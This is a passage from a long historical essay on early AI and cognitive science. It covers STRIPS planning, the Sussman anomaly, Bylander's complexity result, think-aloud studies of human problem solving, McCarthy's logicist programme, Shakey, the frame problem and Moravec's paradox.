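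Balzer found a solution with eight states by hand, and then wrote programs to search for such machines. In the programs' problem space, each operator added one rule of the form "if you are in state Y, with X on your left and Z on your right, change to W". An eight-state machine can have up to 512 such rules, each with eight possible results. The programs showed that no four-state machine would work. They also found several variants of the eight-state machine, but only after Balzer had given them parts of the solution. He had found the original by thinking about signals that travel down the line, reflect and meet. The programs' problem space did not include those ideas. Balzer added some of them as constraints, but found no way to specify the most important ones.

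A good problem space can remove most of the search. Saul Amarel, a visitor from RCA's research laboratories, started with a system for proving theorems of logic in which several rules could apply at each step. He reorganised it so that every operator eliminated one connective, such as "and" or "implies". When no connectives remain, a simple check shows whether the theorem holds. The number of connectives is then a difference that falls with every move and never has to rise, much as with the disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Amarel also devised a third space, in which proofs are diagrams, but nobody could yet say how a program might have got there from the second space by itself.

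### From GPS to STRIPS

STRIPS, the best-known descendant of GPS, removed one piece of the work that people had to do. Richard Fikes, who had come from Carnegie in 1969, and Nils Nilsson wrote it at the Stanford Research Institute in California as a planner for a mobile robot. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described it as a new way to apply theorem proving to problem solving, and the journal version followed in 1971.

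STRIPS describes a situation as a set of logical sentences, such as "block C is on block A". Each operator has a list of conditions that must hold before the robot can use it, a list of sentences it makes true and a list of sentences it makes false. Moving a block from another block to the table looks like this:

```
MOVE C from A to the table
    needs:    C is clear (nothing is on it); C is on A
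    adds:     C is on the table; A is clear
    deletes:  C is on A
```

The planner assumes that anything not on the lists stays the same, so it does not have to prove after every move that the walls are still standing and the other blocks have not moved.

STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds, using the sentences that describe the present situation. If the proof fails, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the present situation and the goal. It then looks for an operator whose added sentences would let the proof continue, and makes that operator's conditions the next goal. This is means-ends analysis, with the same chain of subgoals as in GPS.

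STRIPS did not need a table of connections. To make A clear, the planner could search the operators for one that added "A is clear". Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected GPS to be able to work out its own table by inspecting its rules, and the STRIPS format made this nearly automatic. People still had to write the operators and choose the vocabulary of the sentences. Theorem proving also let STRIPS handle much richer situations than GPS could, since a goal could follow from the planner's stored sentences without being one of them.

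### Three blocks

STRIPS also inherited the assumption that a solver can deal with the parts of a goal one at a time. That assumption fails on a small problem called the Sussman anomaly, after the MIT researcher Gerald Sussman. Block C starts on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, built by moving one block at a time.

The best plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A planner that completes one part of the goal before starting the other can't find this plan, whichever part it takes first.

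| Part of the goal taken first | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to the table, A onto B. Now B is covered, so A to the table, B onto C. This has undone "A on B", so A onto B again. | 5 |
| B on C | B onto C. Now A is under both, so B to the table, C to the table, A onto B. This has undone "B on C", so A to the table, B onto C, A onto B. | 7 |

These totals assume that the planner may undo part of the goal and achieve it again later. A planner that never undoes what it has achieved gets stuck in both cases. The three-move plan makes one move toward "A on B", then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

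Each part of this goal is easy, and the planner makes progress on it, but the steps for one part undo the other. This differs from the failure in the river puzzle, where the measure of progress has to get worse before it gets better. Richard Korf later used the term "serializable" for subgoals that a solver can achieve in some order without undoing earlier ones. The two parts of this goal are not serializable from this starting position.

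A person can fix the example by adding a third condition to the goal, that C should be on the table, and ranking it first. The planner then moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B, which is the best plan. The three conditions now behave like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi. But the person who adds and ranks that condition has already noticed that towers must be built from the bottom up, which is the insight needed to solve the problem. Later planners handled such cases more systematically by leaving the order of steps open and restricting it only when two steps interfered.

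### How hard is planning in general?

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gave strong reasons to doubt that replacing means-ends analysis with a better method would make planning quick for every task. Bylander studied how hard it is to determine whether any plan exists in a simplified version of STRIPS, where a situation is a list of conditions that are each either true or false.

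The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of conditions. With b blocks, this encoding has b² + b conditions and b³ − b² operators, so three blocks require 12 conditions and 18 operators. Twelve true-or-false conditions have 2^12, or 4,096, combinations, although only 13 are possible arrangements of blocks. In general, n conditions allow 2^n situations, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

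Bylander proved that the question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally assume that no fast method solves all cases of any of them.

One half of Bylander's proof shows that planning is no harder than this. It uses a procedure that looks for a halfway situation, a plan to reach it, and another plan from there to the goal, then splits each of those two planning problems in the same way. The procedure has to remember only a few situations at a time. GPS also gained from splitting problems, but this procedure tries every possible halfway point, so it saves memory but not time.

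Bylander showed that planning is at least as hard as answering any question that a computer can answer with moderate memory. He did this by translating computers into planning problems. The conditions record what is in each memory cell and what the machine is about to do, the operators carry out the machine's steps, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine would accept, so a fast planner for every such problem could be used to answer all of those questions quickly.

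Each operator in this translation requires at most two conditions and changes at most two, so the difficulty comes from how the steps combine. The result also holds whether a planner works forwards or backwards, in a fixed order or a flexible one, because it concerns the problem rather than the method used to solve it.

Some restricted kinds of planning are easy. If no operator has any conditions for its use, a planner can quickly determine whether a plan exists. Bylander remarked that this was the only easy case that looked well suited to means-ends analysis, but without conditions there are no subgoals, which were much of what made GPS interesting. A slightly modified version of the blocks problem belongs to another easy class, and can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This solves Sussman's three-block problem in the fewest possible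 moves. With more blocks the method can waste moves, and finding the shortest plan is a hard problem.

These results concern the worst case. A planner may still do well on most of the problems people care about, and Bylander cited other work of his in which most planning problems were easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. He also accepted heuristics as valid where partial or approximate solutions are good enough. The theorem gives reason to doubt that a better general method would make knowledge of the particular task unnecessary, but it does not refute GPS, which was never presented as able to solve every problem. Bylander expected research on general planners to turn into the study of many special kinds of planning problem, each with its own techniques. People would then encode these techniques in a general planner, much as they write different algorithms in one programming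 language.

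## Did people solving problems aloud think as the program did?

Newell and Simon also offered GPS as a theory of human thinking, so the program had to solve problems by roughly the same steps as a person. *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article that shares its title with their 1972 book, describes a strategy of writing a program for each new kind of task, comparing it with people and adjusting it to match them, as they had done for logic.

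A program built this way will resemble the people its makers watched. A fair test therefore needs either new people and new problems, or a much closer comparison than the one that inspired the program.

### Speech as behaviour

The main data were thinking-aloud protocols, which are word-for-word records of what a person says while solving a problem. Many psychologists distrusted them because of an older method, introspection. In the early twentieth century, psychologists at the University of Würzburg asked trained observers a question and then had them describe the experience of answering it. The observers reported thoughts without mental images. Edward Titchener's trained observers at Cornell University reported images, and neither side could show that the other was wrong. The behaviourists, who went on to dominate American psychology, rejected such reports as evidence.

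Thinking aloud is simpler than introspection. People need no training, and they say what they are thinking about as they do the task, without describing what thinking is like. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, treated this speech as behaviour for a theory to explain, like how long a person takes or where they look. They pointed out that behaviourists relied on speech too. If someone in a memory experiment sees "CEF" and says "DAX", the experimenter records the answer as data and doesn't consider it introspection.

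On this view, the researcher does not have to take the speaker's word for anything. If a person says yes when asked whether they used subgoals, that is weak evidence, because they could say yes without remembering anything. But if they mention a particular subgoal while working, and it fits both the problem and their next moves, the remark is hard to explain unless they had that subgoal in mind.

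### One student and one problem

Newell and Simon published their best-known comparison in 1961, in *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought*. An engineering student had to turn one expression on a blackboard into another, using the same twelve logic rules as GPS. He did not know that the expressions were logic, and saw the symbols for "and", "or", "implies" and "not" only as dots, wedges, horseshoes and tildes. He had practised the rules but solved only one such problem before. He told the experimenter which rule to apply, and the experimenter wrote the result on the board.

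The problem was the one that the Paris paper had used to illustrate planning, to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not (not-Q and P)". The target has no R, so the solver has to get rid of two of them. R7 helps by turning "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)", which merges two copies of a letter into one. The opening of the student's record compares with the GPS trace as follows:

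| The student | GPS |
|---|---|
| Considers R8, which keeps half of an "and", but gives it up because he would lose P or Q | Applies R8 to get each half in turn, finds a letter missing each time, and rejects both results |
| Asks for R6 on both halves, to replace "implies" with "or", and hopes to use R7 next | Tries R7, finds "implies" where it needs "or", and applies R6 to the left half and then the right |
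| Sees that R7 almost fits, but one R needs a "not" | Finds a difference in sign between the two Rs |
| Says he should have used R6 on the left half only, and asks for that instead | Applies R6 in reverse to the right half |
| Tries R7, finds "implies" in the way, looks through the rules and says he is lost | Tries R7, finds "implies" in the way, rejects the goal and runs out of things to try |

The student and the program considered the same rules for the same reasons, and both got stuck at "(not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q)". The most informative similarity is that the student wanted R6 because it would let him use R7, which is the kind of subgoal GPS sets up when an operator does not fit.

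The student also differed from GPS in some ways. He rejected R8 in his head and dealt with both halves in one remark, while GPS worked out each result separately. He also asked for R6 on both halves at once. The most serious mismatch came when he said "I should have used rule 6 on only the left hand side" and went back to correct that step. GPS had no mechanism for this, and reached the same expression by applying the rule backwards to what it had. Newell and Simon suggested that the student saw the backwards step as undoing what he had just done, and preferred to fix the original mistake.

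GPS could return to an old goal and try something else, but it had no process for judging that it had made a mistake. In *Introspection in Problem Solving*, Jäkel and Schreiber (2013) argue that this kind of self-observation is often essential to solving hard problems. Good solvers examine their own strategies, evaluate their progress and notice when they are stuck. If so, the student's "should have" remark reflected something missing from the theory.

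Newell and Simon cautioned that they had a great deal of freedom in fitting a program to a single record. A program has many parts, and its makers can adjust them until its trace resembles the record. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, called how to evaluate such a fit "a sore point" in his 1993 review *Problem Solving and Learning*, although he often found the resemblance compelling.

### Digits, chess and a nine-year-old

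The 1972 book applied the method to three tasks: logic, chess and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Its theory was broader than GPS. According to the 1971 summary, people search a problem space one step at a time. They can hold only a few symbols in short-term memory, and need five or ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. Means-ends analysis had been at the centre of the theory for a decade, but Simon and Newell now regarded it as a special case of using information in the problem to decide where to search.

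One of the digit puzzles is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. Each letter stands for a different digit. A solver who always works on the most constrained column can find most of the digits without guessing:

| Digits found | Reason |
|---|---|
| T = 0 | 5 + 5 = 10, with 1 to carry |
| E = 9 | O + E gives O again, so E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0 |
| R = 7 | L + L + 1 is odd, so R is odd. The leftmost column makes R larger than 5, and E is already 9 |
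| A = 4, L = 8 | A + A must give 9, so it needs a carry from L + L + 1 = 17 |
| G = 1 | 5 + G + 1 = 7 |
| N = 6, B = 3, O = 2 | These are the only remaining digits that fit |

There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits. Trying all of them at five a minute would take 50 days without a break. Many people finish within ten minutes, and they find the digits in roughly the order shown. Simon and Newell took this as evidence that people work one step at a time with a small memory. But anyone who avoids guessing will tend to follow this order because of the arithmetic, so a solver with a very different memory could produce it too. Simon and Newell themselves stressed that the behaviour of an adaptable solver mostly reflects the task.

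Chess provides better evidence, because players search in a way that the game does not require. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that they follow one line of moves, return to the position on the board, and then follow another. A program can search more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and switching between them. A small short-term memory would explain why people do not do this.

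In *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1988) shows how a researcher infers a problem space from speech. A nine-year-old called Cathy had to get three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds across a river in a boat that could carry 200. She talked almost entirely about who would sail where and never proposed an overloaded boat. VanLehn inferred that she kept track only of which bank each man and the boat were on, and that she had worked out the permitted loads from the instructions. She may have thought about weights without saying so, and VanLehn accepted that further experiments could refute the inference.

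### Rivers and towers

Missionaries and cannibals was a natural test of GPS as a theory of human thinking, because the program had solved the puzzle. According to Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, James Greeno found in 1974 that GPS explained people's behaviour on it poorly. People put together short runs of correct forward moves instead of working down a stack of subgoals. John Thomas's experiments, published the same year, suggested that people make three or four main decisions and carry out a block of moves after each.

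Simon and Reed (1976), in *Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task*, fitted a computer model to data on how a hint and a second attempt affect performance. Their version of the puzzle had five missionaries, five cannibals and a shortest solution of eleven crossings. People took about 30 moves on average, or about 20 when told one situation they would pass through. In the model, people begin by keeping the two groups balanced on each bank and later switch to moving as many people across as they can. The second strategy is close to difference reduction, but GPS made no such switch.

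In *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (1977), Robin Jeffries and colleagues gave people the same puzzle with four different cover stories. The story greatly affected how many illegal moves people made, but not how many legal moves they needed. A model that combined means-ends heuristics with assumptions about memory and about how people detect illegal moves fitted all four versions. GPS never made illegal moves, so it could not explain why people did.

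Some of these errors seem to come from carelessness. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, analysed 64 students who had solved the puzzle on a computer. Half of them had to complete a tedious task, rating how pleasant ten words were, each time they made a move that let the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. These students made fewer illegal moves, but the penalty did not affect their legal moves.

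The Tower of Hanoi provides much better evidence that people use subgoals. Anderson quotes a person who wanted to move disk 4, noticed that disk 3 was in the way, noticed that disk 1 blocked the place where disk 3 should go, and so moved disk 1. GPS followed the same chain of reasoning. Anderson also cites timing evidence, which does not depend on what people said. In one study, people took longer to make a move when they had to set more subgoals first.

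Anderson attributed the contrast to the structure of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, blocked disks force a person to set subgoals. In the river puzzle, moves rarely depend on each other like this, so people appear to choose only moves that bring them closer to the goal. Under this explanation, means-ends analysis can still serve as a general description, but it is harder to test because a lack of visible subgoals no longer counts as evidence against it.

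Ohlsson's more basic objection was that GPS needed a table of connections for each task, which people facing an unfamiliar problem could not have learned from experience. For logic, this can be partly answered, because a person can work out the table from the rules, and the student in 1961 had the rules in front of him and had practised them. The answer works less well for the water jugs, where the obvious differences are misleading and people still have to find a useful way to look at the problem.

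### Experts work forwards

In the 1970s, psychologists turned from puzzles to subjects that take years to learn, such as physics. A simple physics problem is to find how far a car travels if it starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 4 seconds.

A novice typically starts from the unknown. Distance is average speed times time, so the novice needs the average speed. That is half the final speed, so the next subgoal is the final speed. An expert starts from the numbers given and works out in turn that the final speed is 12 metres per second, the average speed is 6, and the distance is 24 metres. Both use the same equations, but the novice chooses them in the opposite order, by something very like means-ends analysis.

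Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon reported this pattern in 1978, after recording one expert and one novice as they solved 25 textbook problems about motion. The expert took less than a quarter as long as the novice. Two people are too few to establish a general difference, but larger studies also found that experts and novices see problems differently. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1981) asked eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort physics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group them by the objects involved, such as springs or slopes, while the doctoral students tended to group them by the principle needed to solve them.

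William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) found something similar in chess. They showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost this advantage, so the difference came from familiarity with chess positions and not from a better general memory.

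In VanLehn's summary, the hypothesis behind such work is that experts recognise a problem as similar to ones they have met before and retrieve a solution instead of searching for one. The problems in these studies were hard for the novices and easy for the experts, so they do not show that experts stop searching when they find a problem hard. But the results suggest that GPS resembled a capable beginner more than an expert.

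### When people misreport their thinking

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known attack on verbal reports in 1977. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their behaviour and instead give explanations that seem plausible. In several settings, people's explanations of their own behaviour were no more accurate than observers' guesses.

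Ericsson and Simon accepted these findings but attributed them to the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report only information that passes through short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to hold the intermediate result 315 and can report it. Someone who adds 3 to 4 retrieves 7 directly and has no intermediate result to report. If the shoppers never paid attention to position, they could not report it and had to guess when asked for their reasons.

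In the model, the effect of talking aloud also depends on what people are asked to say. If they just say the words already in their mind, talking should not change their thinking. Putting an image into words takes extra time but should leave the course of thought the same. Explaining their reasons can change their thinking, because it brings in information they would not otherwise have considered.

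In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best compared people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of -0.03, but asking people to describe or explain their thinking helped them perform better. Talking tended to make people slower. These results fit the model well, but Ericsson had helped to create it, and some other experiments have found that talking hinders people in recognising faces or solving insight puzzles.

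An unchanged score does not prove that a record is complete or accurate. A person could solve a puzzle just as well while leaving half of their thoughts unspoken. The case for trusting a thinking-aloud protocol also depends on whether it agrees with the person's moves and timing, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

### From 95 pages to 640 people

The method also faded for practical reasons. Ohlsson, who had used it, estimated that a single record could take 10 to 30 hours to analyse. The 1972 book has 95 pages on one person's 20-minute attempt at DONALD + GERALD.

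Even a successful analysis explained only how one person had solved one problem. People differ in how they solve problems as well as in how fast. Given a verbal puzzle about the order of coloured blocks, some of Ohlsson's subjects tried to picture the whole stack, while others eliminated possible answers one by one, and an average of the two strategies would describe neither. Ohlsson came to see fitting programs to individual records as overfitting, in which a theory matches accidental details of the data.

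Automatic transcription and language models have removed much of the labour of analysing think-aloud recordings. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, a player could answer (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Software transcribed the recordings and turned each into a graph of the steps the player had considered. Its coding agreed moderately well with that of human coders. Researchers can now look for patterns across hundreds of graphs, which addresses part of the problem of generalising from individual records. But the game is still a small, well-defined puzzle that people can reason through aloud.

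### Thinking that leaves no words

Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports, but their account also implies limits on what the reports can reveal. In their model, recognising something familiar can take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its intermediate steps never enter short-term memory. They compared practising a skill to compiling a computer program, which makes the program run faster but hides its intermediate steps. A chess master can say that a knight is in danger but not how they saw it, and a fluent speaker cannot report how they put a sentence together.

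Thinking-aloud protocols record the slow, deliberate part of thought, which comes in steps that people can name. This is also the part that most resembles a program like GPS. The protocols give good evidence that people facing an unfamiliar puzzle search selectively, a few steps at a time, and often set subgoals. They cannot show that perception, skill or language works the same way, because people can say little about those processes. By 1971, Simon and Newell had tested their theory in detail on only three tasks, all highly structured and symbolic, and that year they named perception and language as principal subjects for the next decade.

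## Why did common-sense psychology suggest logic and separate modules?

Common-sense psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs, goals and reasoning. If Anna takes an umbrella, her neighbour assumes that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Such explanations suggested to AI researchers that a program should store beliefs as sentences and reason from them by logic. They also suggested that a mind has separate parts for seeing, remembering, reasoning and planning, which engineers could build one at a time.

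The umbrella supports neither conclusion by itself. They rest on four claims that people often run together, each with its own defenders and evidence.

### Four claims

One claim is that people can report how they think. Ericsson and Simon defended a limited version of it, for slow and deliberate thought.

Almost everyone assumes in daily life that thinking consists of having beliefs and goals and acting on them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended this view by pointing to its predictions. If a colleague phones to say she will fly in on Tuesday, you know which airport to meet her at, and no physicist could work that out from the state of her brain. The philosopher Paul Churchland replied in 1981 that common-sense psychology could still be a false theory, since it explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness.

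The claim that beliefs are sentences in the head, and that thinking applies rules of inference to them, goes a step further. Fodor argued for inner sentences in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes designed AI systems around stored sentences. But a system can act as if it had a belief without storing a sentence that expresses it, as an example from another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, shows. A programmer said of a rival chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted the program's moves, but no line of the program contained that rule.

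The claim that the mind divides into parts such as perception, memory and planning has different origins. Philosophers had long spoken of mental faculties, and nineteenth-century neurologists found that damage to one area of the brain could take away speech and leave other abilities largely intact. This evidence does not show whether any of the parts works by logic.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, were unusually open about basing a design on common-sense psychology. They built their definition of intelligence on "structures apparent to introspection", such as knowledge of facts, and named two risks: people might only think that they use facts, and something could behave intelligently without being organised in this way. They still considered this approach the best bet, partly because sentences such as "John is at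 home" can express the partial knowledge people have, which a list of particle positions cannot. They conceded that ordinary language can't express what people know about recognising a particular face.

### The Advice Taker

McCarthy had proposed a program of this kind, the Advice Taker, at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. People would improve the program by typing in sentences, and it would deduce what followed from each new sentence and the ones it already had. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky said they planned to write it in McCarthy's new language, Lisp.

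McCarthy's example is a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The stored sentences include these:

```
at(I, desk)        at(desk, home)       at(car, home)
at(home, county)   at(airport, county)
walkable(home)     drivable(county)     want(at(I, airport))
```

Other sentences state general rules. If a place is walkable, I can walk between any two points in it. If a place is drivable and I am at the car, I can drive between any two points in it. The table shows how the Advice Taker could deduce what to do, and how the same trip would look in the style of GPS.

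| Step | Deduction from sentences | Means-ends analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so I can walk to the car | I am at the desk and want to be at the airport. The difference is a long distance |
| 2 | If I walk there, I will be at the car | The table of connections lists driving for long distances |
| 3 | Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, so I can then drive to the airport | Driving requires me to be at the car. The difference is a short distance |
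| 4 | If I drive there, I will be at the airport, which is what I want | The table lists walking for short distances, so I walk to the car |
| 5 | Therefore, walk to the car | I drive to the airport, and no difference remains |

Both methods use symbols, an explicit goal and an intermediate step, but they keep their knowledge in different places. The sentence "the car is at home" could help with any trip or answer a question about where the car is, while the table entry that links long distances to driving only helps to choose an operator. But the entry specifies what GPS should try next, which the sentences do not. From the five facts about places, the Advice Taker could also deduce four others, such as that the desk is in the county, none of which helps with the trip.

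McCarthy drew much the same contrast. He wrote that logic was the subject matter of the Logic Theorist, while the heuristics were in the program. He wanted to state the heuristics as sentences too. GPS also treated formulas only as objects to rewrite, so Newell and Simon had built goals and symbols into their program without using rules of inference to drive its reasoning.

The linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the proposal at the symposium, saying in *Discussion of the Paper* that it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He argued that the example's conclusion did not really follow, because the man might do better to call a taxi or cancel his flight, and that the example left out time. His main question was how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the relevant ones. He thought this was orders of magnitude harder than Newell and Simon's problem of finding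 heuristics for propositional logic. McCarthy answered that the example was a way to study kinds of reasoning, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this level. Once researchers had solved them, he said, they could easily make the model more complex.

McCarthy and Hayes later divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the stored facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solution. They said that most work in AI had gone into the heuristic part, and devoted their own paper entirely to the epistemological part. They described a "Missouri program", named after the state's "Show me" motto, which would check proofs that a person gave it but not try to find any. For Newell and Simon, finding the solution was the main problem. In Newell's list of the disputes in AI's history, "epistemology versus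 heuristics" begins in 1960 and "theorem-proving versus problem-solving" in 1965, and neither had ended by 1983.

### A robot made of parts

The Stanford Research Institute combined the two approaches in Shakey, a mobile robot it developed from 1966 to 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, and a computer controlled it by radio. It operated in half a dozen rooms containing large painted blocks (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017).

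To move a block to another room, Shakey first used its camera to locate objects. Its programs recorded the results in a world model, a set of logical sentences such as "object o1 is in room r2" and "door d1 is open". The planner, STRIPS, used these sentences to work out a sequence of actions, and other programs carried them out. Researchers call this design "sense, model, plan, act". It resembles the common-sense story in which a person looks around, forms beliefs, decides what to do and does it.

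The parts also matched the way researchers had divided up their field. Peter Hart, one of Shakey's builders, recalled that the 1965 proposal aimed to combine all the subfields of AI, including reasoning, planning, learning, vision and language, in one system. A group that specialised in planning could work on the planner and leave vision to another group.

The second version of Shakey, finished in 1971, was more flexible than the four-word summary suggests. Its routine for going through a door was a list of conditions and actions. If Shakey was in front of an open door, it went through; if it was only near the open door, it lined itself up; and if the door's state was unknown, it took a picture. After each action the routine returned to the top of the list, so Shakey could recover from a bad turn without a new plan. A separate program, PLANEX, monitored the whole plan and could replan when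 something went wrong.

In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon similarly said it was becoming possible to assemble large intelligent systems in a modular way from basic components, such as schemes for representing goals, procedures for controlling search, pattern matchers and programs for parsing language. A programmer can reuse these components, and one pattern matcher could serve vision, memory and planning. Simon had argued in 1962 that complex systems develop more easily from stable parts, because an interruption then destroys only the part under construction. That is a good reason to build in modules, but it does not imply that the modules must be the faculties that common sense names.

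In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor used "module" in a narrower sense. His modules are fast, automatic systems for perception and language that are largely cut off from the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, and it still looks longer after you have measured both and know they are equal. Fodor thought that reasoning and planning were not modular in this sense, because any belief might turn out to be relevant to them. So although Shakey's engineers treated its planner as a module, it did not model anything Fodor would have called one.

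### What an action leaves alone

Researchers who wrote common sense as logic soon encountered the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. McCarthy and Hayes encountered it while formalising a telephone call. A person has a telephone and a directory, and plans to look up a friend's number and dial it while the friend is at home. The stored sentences implied that the person would know the number after looking it up, but not that the person would still have a telephone or that the friend would still be at home, so the program could not prove that the plan would work.

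McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding a statement that looking up a number changes neither fact. But every action may need such a statement for every fact, so 20 actions and 50 facts may need 1,000 statements. GPS had avoided the problem because its operators produced a complete new object each time. STRIPS avoided most of it by listing what each operator changes, which Kuipers and colleagues call a practical solution. But those lists have to be complete. If a robot pushes a box with a telephone on it, and the operator lists only the box's new position, the model will still have the telephone in its old position.

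The call can also fail for reasons that nobody listed. McCarthy and Hayes gave the examples of a torn page, a blind caller, a misprint and a broken telephone system, and pointed out that one can always think of more. They suggested including sentences in which dialling "normally" leads to a conversation, which the program could use unless it had information to the contrary. This departs from ordinary logic, in which a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers call reasoning non-monotonic if new premises can cancel old conclusions.

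Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale found a simple case that the main non-monotonic systems of the mid-1980s could not handle. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Facts normally persist, and a shot from a loaded gun kills. The obvious conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, which breaks the rule of persistence once, because Fred stops being alive. But if the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, Fred survives, and that story also breaks the rule only once. The systems selected the stories with the fewest exceptions, so they could not choose between the two.

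Introspection had not revealed this. A person planning a telephone call may report thinking about the number, but not thinking that looking it up will leave the telephone where it is. People notice themselves using only a small part of the facts that a program must be given or must assume by default.

### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott had been one of the "logicists", who wanted to write down common-sense knowledge in logic before deciding how programs would use it. Reichgelt (1987) also counts Hayes, McCarthy, Robert Moore, James Allen and Jerry Hobbs among the logicists. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott gave up the position. He argued that it made sense only if a large part of thinking was deduction, and that it was not. For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup and infers how it got there is looking for a good explanation, which cannot be deduced from the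 cup.

McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written while McDermott's article was circulating before publication. He agreed that reasoning about the soda cup takes more than deduction but maintained that deduction is an essential part of it. His own group had already produced two systems that gave the right answer about Fred. He expected that anyone who devised a rival way to express general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. He also conceded that nobody had yet succeeded in writing down what people know, and that even toy worlds raised serious unsolved problems.

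Hayes had proposed the most ambitious attempt in 1978, a formal theory of everything people know about everyday physics. According to *The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998), later researchers instead worked on small "microworlds", each covering a narrow range of phenomena. That counts against McCarthy's reply to Bar-Hillel. McCarthy was right that the conceptual difficulties appeared in tiny examples, but solving some of them did not make it easy to scale up.

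Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, mostly sided with McDermott. He thought the mistake was to treat reasoning as a structure of conclusions rather than something an agent does. Most valid deductions are a waste of time, and the axioms alone can't determine which ones are worth making. Two agents with the same beliefs may reason well or badly depending on what they want. Doyle therefore kept beliefs and goals but gave up the idea that thinking is mainly deduction. He still wanted researchers to write down knowledge before programming, as long as they included preferences and plans.

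### Easy to do and hard to program

Shakey's builders underestimated how much work vision would take. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints their 1966 ground rules, which included doing no extensive research on vision. They considered vision one of the most important problems in the field, but judged existing methods "more than adequate" for the project. Very little usable technology actually existed, and they had to start a vision effort of their own.

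They also made the world easier for the robot to see by painting each surface one colour, choosing floor tiles with no visible markings and arranging the lighting to remove most shadows. They later wrote that the main result of their vision work was perhaps an appreciation of how complex the problem was, and that their first step had been "very small indeed". Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) similarly wrote that people commonly think the robot's tasks in general need little intelligence, but that these tasks pose important conceptual problems.

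Hans Moravec gave this observation its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Others named the observation Moravec's paradox. Moravec had met the difficulty in his own work at Stanford, where in 1979 his camera-guided cart took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

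In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky suggested that people know as little about how they think of ordinary things as about how they get creative ideas, and maybe less, because they are so used to everyday thought that they never wonder about it. This fits Ericsson and Simon's account, in which fast, practised processes leave nothing to report. A designer who relies on introspection will therefore see deliberate reasoning in detail but perception as a single simple step. The paradox is good evidence against planning research around how much effort a task seems to take. It is weaker evidence about how perception works, and it does not show that reasoning is easy, since everyday reasoning about telephones and guns was also hard to program.

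### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, rejected both logic and separate modules. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. In practice, this meant getting all knowledge from sensors and expressing all goals as physical action. Brooks found that a system built this way soon no longer needed traditional symbols, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date, and a robot can look at it again whenever it needs to.

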